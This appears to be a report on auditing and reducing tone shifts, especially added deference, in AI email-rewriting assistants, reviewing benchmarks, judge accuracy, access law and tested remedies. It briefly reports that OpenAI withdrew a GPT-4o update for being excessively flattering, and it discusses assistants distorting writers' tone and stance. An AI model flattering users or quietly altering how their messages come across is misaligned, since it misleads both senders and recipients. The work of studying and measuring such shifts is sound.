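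A tone audit can be badly wrong when it judges messages by another culture's standard of politeness. Under *taarof*, a Persian system of ritual politeness, a passenger in Iran whose taxi driver says "Be my guest this time" should insist on paying, and a warm thank-you is a mistake. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 in situations like this. A standard classifier rated 84.5% of the model's responses polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations.

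The researchers got around the problem by giving GPT-4 a description of what Persian etiquette required in each situation and asking only whether the response met it. GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones in 94% of a sample of 50. A judge that doesn't know a community's norms can still apply them if someone who knows them writes them down. For Ana's office, that might be a note that people use first names with managers and apologise only for mistakes.

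A judge can pass the pooled version of Omar and colleagues' test while misreading a minority of the raters. The researchers suggest running the test separately for each group.

### Four benchmarks for one rewrite

There is no correct level of deference for an email to a manager, so an auditor has to compare a rewrite with a benchmark. Suppose readers give one of Ana's rewritten emails 4.5 out of 7 for deference. The auditor's conclusion would depend heavily on which benchmark they used.

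| Benchmark | Score | Difference of the rewrite | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's draft | 2.0 | +2.5 | How far the assistant changed her tone |
| How deferential Ana says she wants to seem | 3.0 | +1.5 | How far it missed her aim |
| The average of several human editors' versions | 4.0 | +0.5 | How unusual the change is |
| What people in Joel's position expect | 5.0 | −0.5 | Whether it suits its reader |

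The rewrite is much too deferential by the first benchmark and not deferential enough by the last.

Ana's draft is the easiest benchmark to obtain, and the only one that needs no extra participants. But she asked for help because she wasn't satisfied with it. Many people in Röttger and colleagues' experiment thought the AI's paragraph reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did, so an auditor can't assume that a rewrite that differs from the draft also differs from what the writer meant.

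Ana's stated intention is closer to what matters, provided the auditor asks for it before she sees the rewrite. In the example, her draft missed her aim by 1 point in one direction and the rewrite missed it by 1.5 in the other, which is a much smaller failure than the 2.5-point shift suggests. But people's stated wishes can conflict with their choices. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, then chose text that made them seem so. Ana may also mean something different by "3 out of 7" than her readers do.

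Human editors show what a competent person would do with the same instruction as an AI assistant. Pei and Jurgens asked 257 people to make Enron emails sound more polite in a work setting. Average politeness ratings rose from 2.8 to 3.6 out of 5, and the emails became 26% longer. Software also scored them as more formal and slightly less certain. These edits are a useful public baseline for a "make it more polite" button, but not for a "polish" button, which doesn't ask for extra politeness.

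Recipients' norms are the best guide to whether an email will be well received, but they are the hardest to collect because the auditor needs people who know Joel's workplace. The norms can also be bad, as in a company where everybody grovels. Asking readers which version they prefer is easier but measures something different. For example, people in Zhao and Hawkins' experiment usually preferred the models' replies, although the models hedged even their praise.

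An audit of a general product should measure the shift in tone against the writer's draft, and use the writer's stated intention to decide whether the shift is unwelcome. Human editors' revisions are a better standard when the complaint is that the software makes changes people wouldn't. The report should always name the comparison, as in "more deferential than the draft" or "more deferential than the writer wanted", rather than just saying "too deferential".

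### Meaning that isn't in the email

Li and colleagues' judge matched the human label for 91% of the Werewolf utterances on which the two researchers agreed. On 135 pieces of feedback from Zhao and Hawkins's data, it was right for only 70%. It recognised all 31 blunt comments but only one of the 14 hints. The judge was given only the words, while the people who labelled the feedback also knew what the speaker really thought, so they could tell when "It was interesting" was a polite way of avoiding the truth.

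Joel has the same advantage over any outside rater, because he knows whether Ana usually apologises and whether they argued last week. An auditor can give raters some of this context by showing them the earlier messages in the thread and a sentence about the relationship. Asking senders what they meant and recipients what they understood would be better still.

That requires private correspondence, and Ana can't consent on Joel's behalf to share his half of it. People who volunteer their emails will probably leave out the dismissals, complaints and apologies in which tone matters most. The auditor could partly solve these problems by running the scoring on participants' own computers and collecting only the scores. Colleagues could instead write realistic messages to each other for the test, which protects privacy but leaves them with less at stake. Employers already hold their staff's email,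 but an employer who has it rated for deference has created a surveillance system, whatever the purpose.

### Products that change after the audit

A company can change an assistant's tone suddenly, which can make an audit's results out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Results for one model also may not hold for its successor. Pagan and colleagues' judges scored cover letters by GPT-4o-mini 0.44 points above their average on a ten-point scale, and letters by the newer GPT-5-mini 0.12 points below it.

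It is best to repeat an audit, using the same messages and instructions each time. Some of the messages should stay secret so that nobody can tune the product to them. The auditor also has to keep the same judge or have the new judge rescore the old rewrites. Otherwise a change in the judge will look like a change in the assistant.

Models can give different answers to identical requests, so a difference between two versions means little until the auditor knows how much the results vary when the same version is run repeatedly. When Li and colleagues replayed their games without rewriting anything, 14% of the other players' votes changed.

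How much an outsider can find out depends on access:

| Question | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| How much does the assistant shift tone today? | An ordinary account and permission to run automated tests |
| Did an update change the shift? | The old and new versions, each with a fixed label |
| Does the assistant adapt to a user's past emails? | Test accounts whose message history the auditor controls |
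| Is a hidden instruction responsible? | The instructions, and a way to run the assistant without them |
| What do people finally send? | Drafts and sent messages from people who have consented |

Developer interfaces often provide the first two, at least until the company retires the old version. The rest usually depend on its cooperation.

Existing law gives researchers little help in getting access. The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers studying systemic risks request internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That could help with an audit of a rewriting tool on a large social network. But the Act's preamble excludes email and private messaging, which people use to write to their managers, from its definition of an online platform. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and appoint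 independent experts to do so, but it gives researchers no right to demand access.

US law gives researchers no general right of access. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that breaking a website's terms of service to test it for discrimination is not a crime under federal hacking law, but the company can still close the researchers' accounts. For now, the people best placed to audit an email assistant are its developer and large customers, who can make access a condition of their contracts.

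### Which claims can an audit support?

| Claim | Can an audit support it now? |
|---|---|
| This version makes messages like these 0.5 points more deferential on average | Yes, if people have checked the scores |
| It adds more deference when the recipient is a manager | Yes, by swapping the recipient's rank |
| It shifts tone more for people writing in a second language | Yes, if the scores are equally accurate for both groups |
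| The new version is more deferential than the old one | Yes, with the same messages and judge |
| It makes people too deferential | Only against a stated benchmark |
| An instruction from the company causes the shift | Only with access to the instructions |
| It has harmed Ana's relationship with Joel | No |
| The company intended the shift | No |

An average result may not hold for an individual message. Suppose rewrites are on average 0.5 points more deferential than the originals, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the shifts are normally distributed, about a third of the rewrites are less deferential than the originals, and Ana's could be among them. Even if the auditor scored all of her emails, the scores would measure only her wording. The auditor would have to ask Joel how he read the emails and whether he lost confidence in her for some other reason.

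Tone scores can't establish intent, because a deliberate setting and an accident of training can produce the same apologies. A line in the company's instructions such as "soften messages to managers" would be good evidence of intent, even if the audit found that it had no effect.

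## Can tone shifts be reduced?

A remedy can act on the sender, the instruction, the model's choice of text, or the screen where the sender reviews the result. Most tests so far have measured political stance, writing style or user satisfaction. Nobody seems to have tested a remedy specifically for added deference.

### Warning the sender

The simplest remedy is a notice like the ones that remind chatbot users to check important facts. Röttger and colleagues tested this with 669 new writers, who did the same task as in the main experiment. Most saw a pop-up that they had to acknowledge before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between it and their own. Depending on the group, the pop-up described changes that writers tend to dislike (seeming more extreme and less open-minded), changes they tend to like (seeming clearer and more relevant), or both.

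Writers who saw no warning edited 23.1% of the AI's paragraphs and preferred them to their own 57.8% of the time. None of the warnings reliably changed either figure.

Röttger and colleagues tested only one kind of measure aimed at users, so they go too far in inferring that such measures can't stop unwelcome changes from spreading. Their pop-up told writers what AI tends to do, and writers could believe it while assuming that the paragraph in front of them was fine. A warning that pointed to specific changes, such as two apologies that Ana didn't write, would be different. The groups were also fairly small. With about 160 writers making three choices each, the experiment would probably have missed a change in preference of less than about nine percentage points.

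### Asking the assistant to preserve tone

Ana could instead tell the assistant what not to change. One of Chen and Chen's prompts, for example, includes an instruction to preserve "the writer's exact tone, attitude and emotional intensity".

Instructions to preserve the writer's tone help somewhat. When van Nuenen asked three current models to improve personal stories while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, the average change in style was 32% smaller than with a plain request to improve them. The reduction was 38% for GPT-5.4, 33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most features still moved in the same direction as with the plain request. Belem and colleagues also had partial success with prompts meant to stop models from changing how certain a claim sounds.

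The instruction cut the changes in emotion words and word length by about 55%, but the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10% to 15%. Van Nuenen suggests that such prompts are better at stopping a model from adding things than at stopping it from removing them. If so, they might stop a model from adding some apologies to Ana's message, but not from removing the blunt sentence that shows she is annoyed. Contractions don't fit this explanation, though. Models normally remove them, but with the voice-preserving prompt they kept about as many as the original stories had.

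Röttger and colleagues had less success with a longer instruction. In an experiment with 769 writers, they added 113 words to the prompt, telling the model that AI makes people seem more politically extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should not distort the writer's stance. Without the instruction, AI assistance made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. With it, the shift was 6.2 points, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The instruction may have helped slightly, but most of the shift remained. The models were writing from bullet points, so they had no paragraph whose tone they could copy.

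### Asking for less editing

A sender can also ask the assistant for a lighter edit. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measured how much of a person's writing style survives different requests. They trained two programs to recognise authors from their original texts, then tested whether the programs could still identify them from new messages that an assistant had rewritten. One program used short sequences of letters and words, and the other, LUAR, is a neural network designed to recognise an author's style.

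This is how often each program named the right author before and after an assistant rewrote the text for clarity and professionalism:

| Texts | Letters and words: before | After | LUAR: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs (50 authors) | 81.0% | 42.5% | 81.5% | 15.0% |
| Enron emails (20 authors) | 93.8% | 65.1% | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| News articles (25 authors) | 91.0% | 81.0% | 71.0% | 70.0% |

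LUAR could still identify the journalists because each one consistently wrote about the same subjects. Some of the accuracy lost on the emails came from changes to sign-offs and quoted text. When Malik and Awan removed the sign-offs and quoted text beforehand, LUAR's accuracy still fell by 39 points, compared with 52.5 when they were left in.

The program that used letters and words lost far fewer points on blogs after grammar-only editing than after a full rewrite (5 compared with 38.5). On emails, it lost 3.7 points after grammar-only editing, which could be chance. Chen and Chen similarly found that a grammar-only request preserved nearly all of a message's politeness signal.

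Asking the assistant to improve the text while preserving the author's voice was less effective. The simpler program lost less of its ability to identify the author, but LUAR still lost most of its ability. Malik and Awan conclude that prompting isn't enough, but their main assistant was a very small model (1.5 billion parameters) that may be bad at following such an instruction. They found similar losses with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash, but give figures for those models only for full rewrites. Van Nuenen's results are better evidence of what the prompt does in current products.

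Recognising an author is also different from measuring tone. An assistant could keep all of Ana's punctuation habits and still add an apology, or remove those habits without making her sound more deferential. The result matters for tone mainly because Joel will find it harder to notice when Ana is unusually cross if her emails read like everyone else's.

Asking for grammar-only edits is the safest option for writers who are happy with their tone, although even these edits occasionally reverse a claim. They don't help writers who want to make an email sound less rude.

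### Choosing among several drafts

Röttger and colleagues had the most success when they changed how the system selected its text. They trained two reward models, which score text, on readers' ratings from the main experiment. One predicted where readers would place an AI paragraph on a scale from 0 (strongly against the proposition) to 100 (strongly in favour). The other used the writer's bullet points to predict where readers would place the paragraph the writer would have written alone.

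The assistant then wrote ten candidate paragraphs. For each candidate, the software calculated how much more extreme it would seem than the writer's own paragraph:

$$\delta = |\text{candidate's score} - 50| - |\text{writer's predicted score} - 50|$$

It multiplied the size of this difference by 0.688 if the candidate was more extreme, or by 0.448 if the candidate was more moderate, because more writers objected to seeming too extreme than too moderate. The writer received the candidate with the lowest penalty.

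Suppose the predicted score for the writer's own paragraph is 70, which is 20 points from neutral.

| Candidate's score | Distance from neutral | δ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 34 | +14 | 9.6 |
| 76 | 26 | +6 | 4.1 |
| 62 | 12 | −8 | 3.6 |

The software would choose the third candidate, even though the second is closer to 70. The formula also wouldn't penalize a candidate that scored 30 and so argued for the other side, because 30 is as far from neutral as 70. Such candidates are probably rare when the model is working from the writer's own reasons.

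The method reduced the polarising effect by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But with it, writers strictly preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% without it.

Röttger and colleagues think this happened because readers' impressions of a writer tend to be correlated. A writer who calls a policy "a disaster" seems more extreme than one who says it "has drawbacks", but also surer of the point. In the ratings, seeming extreme had a correlation of 0.60 with seeming confident, 0.52 with seeming clear and 0.28 with seeming knowledgeable. Software that picks the less extreme paragraph will therefore often pick one that also seems less confident. In general, the more closely an impression was related to extremity, the more this selection weakened AI's effect on it. AI's boost to perceived confidence shrank by 27.3%, to clarity by 26.9% and to knowledge by 16.7%.

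This explains the side effects well, but the link to writers' preferences is less certain. Asking a model for several candidates at once might itself produce worse paragraphs. The experiment didn't include a comparison group that received one of the ten candidates at random, which would have shown whether the selection made the paragraphs worse.

The same approach could work for deference. Scoring would be easier, because Ana's draft already exists when she asks for a rewrite and the software can measure its deference directly instead of predicting it from notes. But somebody would first have to collect thousands of deference ratings, and the scores would be unreliable for single emails. The two stance models had average errors of 6 and 9 points on new texts, about as large as the effect they were meant to correct.

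Less deference might also make Ana seem ruder, if readers' impressions of deference and courtesy are closely linked. Politeness theory suggests a way to avoid this, because people express warmth and deference with different wording. The software could look for candidates that keep the thanks and drop the apology. It is unknown whether readers would separate the two impressions.

### Tools that ask about the recipient

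Tone shifts arise partly because instructions like "make this more professional" give the assistant very little information. The email tool in *PersonaMail* prompts the sender to describe the relationship and the purpose of the message before it writes anything. It then divides the draft into parts, such as the greeting, justification and closing, and labels the strategy behind each one. A sender could change "apology first" to "direct notice" in the opening without touching the rest. The tool also saves corrections and offers them again as one-click fixes.

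Sixteen people compared the new tool with the usual setup of Gemini's chat window and Gmail. They rated their first drafts 5.81 out of 7 with the new tool and 4.31 with the usual setup. After revision, the ratings were 6.94 and 6.12. The first email took longer with the new tool (about 18 minutes against 15), but later ones took about 9 minutes, and people found the work less demanding.

These results are encouraging but weak. Everyone used Gemini and Gmail first, and the later emails were deliberately similar to the first, so practice may have favored the new tool. Participants rated their own emails, and no recipient read them. The evaluation therefore shows that people liked the control, but not that their emails gave a truer impression of them.

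The corrections people saved, though, included "don't be too humble" and "remove the pleasantries", so at least some users noticed excessive deference and wanted less of it.

A tool that remembers corrections can also preserve bad habits. *PersonaMail* warns that someone who always apologises to senior colleagues might save that style and repeat it without thinking. It proposes that such tools occasionally prompt users to reconsider what they have saved. The saved settings could also reveal whom Ana is afraid of, so an employer shouldn't be able to read them.

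Other tools learn style from a person's past writing. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) found that people accepted more suggestions and felt more ownership of the text when the suggestions matched their style. *Small Is Enough* (2026) describes a small model that moves AI-edited text back towards one user's style without sending personal documents to an outside company. Its tests covered a single user.

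Ana's sense that an email "sounds like me" may not be a reliable check on whether it does. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. The participants' edits moved the drafts towards their own style, but the results were still closer to AI writing than to what they wrote alone. Yet they thought the edited drafts represented their style just as well as their unassisted writing did. Some of the measured gap may be due to subject matter, because people wrote their unassisted texts for different tasks.

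### Showing senders how a message may come across

Several tools comment on a draft instead of replacing it. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) presents one that highlights passages and can explain how a reader might see them. Superhuman's *Reader Reactions user guide* describes a commercial version for Grammarly users. The sender picks an audience, such as a manager or client, and the software predicts what that reader will remember, ask or find confusing, then offers revisions. The guide gives no evidence that the predictions match real managers' reactions. The predictions also depend on the reader's role, so Ana would learn how a generic manager might react rather than how Joel might.

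In *TwIPS*, Haroon and Dogar (2024) tested a texting app with eight autistic adults. Before sending a message, users could preview the recipient's likely emotional reaction. If the app classified the message as blunt, it also suggested softer wording, which users could ignore by pressing "send" again. Participants rated their wish to keep using each feature at 5.88 out of 7 for the preview and 5.13 for the suggested wording. The recipients in the test were simulated, so the study can't show whether the previews were accurate.

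The app is also biased, because it warns when a message is too blunt but not when it is too apologetic. If Ana always followed its advice, her messages would become softer and softer. A preview meant to reduce tone shifts would need to warn about both.

A similar tool for online discussions warns people when a draft reply might raise the tension. *Thread With Caution* (2022) surveyed the tool's users: 35 people remembered seeing the feedback change, and 11 reported using more objective language. This suggests that feedback on a specific draft can influence what people write, unlike the general warnings Röttger and colleagues tested. But these are self-reports, and the tool was meant to change users' tone.

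None of these studies shows that a preview helps senders come across as they intend. To test that, researchers could ask senders how deferential they want to seem, show the preview to half of them, and have the real recipients rate how deferential the messages seem. If the preview works, the ratings should match senders' intentions more closely for the half who saw it.

It may be simpler to keep the sender's own words. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who used AI for advice or information, or not at all, wrote essays that resembled those of people without access to it. They also felt the essays were in their own voice. However, participants chose how to use the AI.

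### What if people prefer the changed text?

A company that reduces tone shifts may make its product less popular. In the selection experiment, halving the polarising effect lowered preference by about ten percentage points. The changes that writers found most acceptable in the main experiment also tended to be the largest, as one would expect if developers train models on what people like. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to make assistants less distorting unless someone finds a way to avoid this trade-off.

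Perhaps tone shifts shouldn't be reduced. If Ana's draft is harsher than she intended, a softer version represents her better. Many of the people Haroon and Dogar's app is meant to help already spend a lot of time and effort rewording messages so that others won't take them badly, and an assistant that does this for them saves them that work.

Some evidence suggests that AI rewriting can improve a message's tone. In Nguyen and colleagues' workplace game, many human emails had the right message but the wrong tone. When GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Haiku rewrote people's emails refusing an engineer a private office, nearly all the rewrites succeeded, compared with 40% of the emails the models wrote alone. However, software judged the emails, not human recipients.

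This argument is convincing when the sender wants the change itself, but weaker when the change comes with others that the sender wants more. Ana might accept two apologies because the rest of the email is much better than hers, and her choice shows only that she prefers the whole email to her own.

Developers could respect both kinds of preference by making "polish" preserve deference as far as possible and offering a separate control for people who want to change it, for example to sound humbler. The default matters because few writers edit what they receive.

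Researchers could test how much correction people want by offering them two rewrites that are equally clear but differ in deference. If most people chose the less deferential one, the extra deference in current products would be an unwanted side effect. If most chose the more deferential one, even after seeing how recipients judged both, there would be little reason to correct it for their sake. Joel might still object if the emails led him to think Ana was afraid of him.
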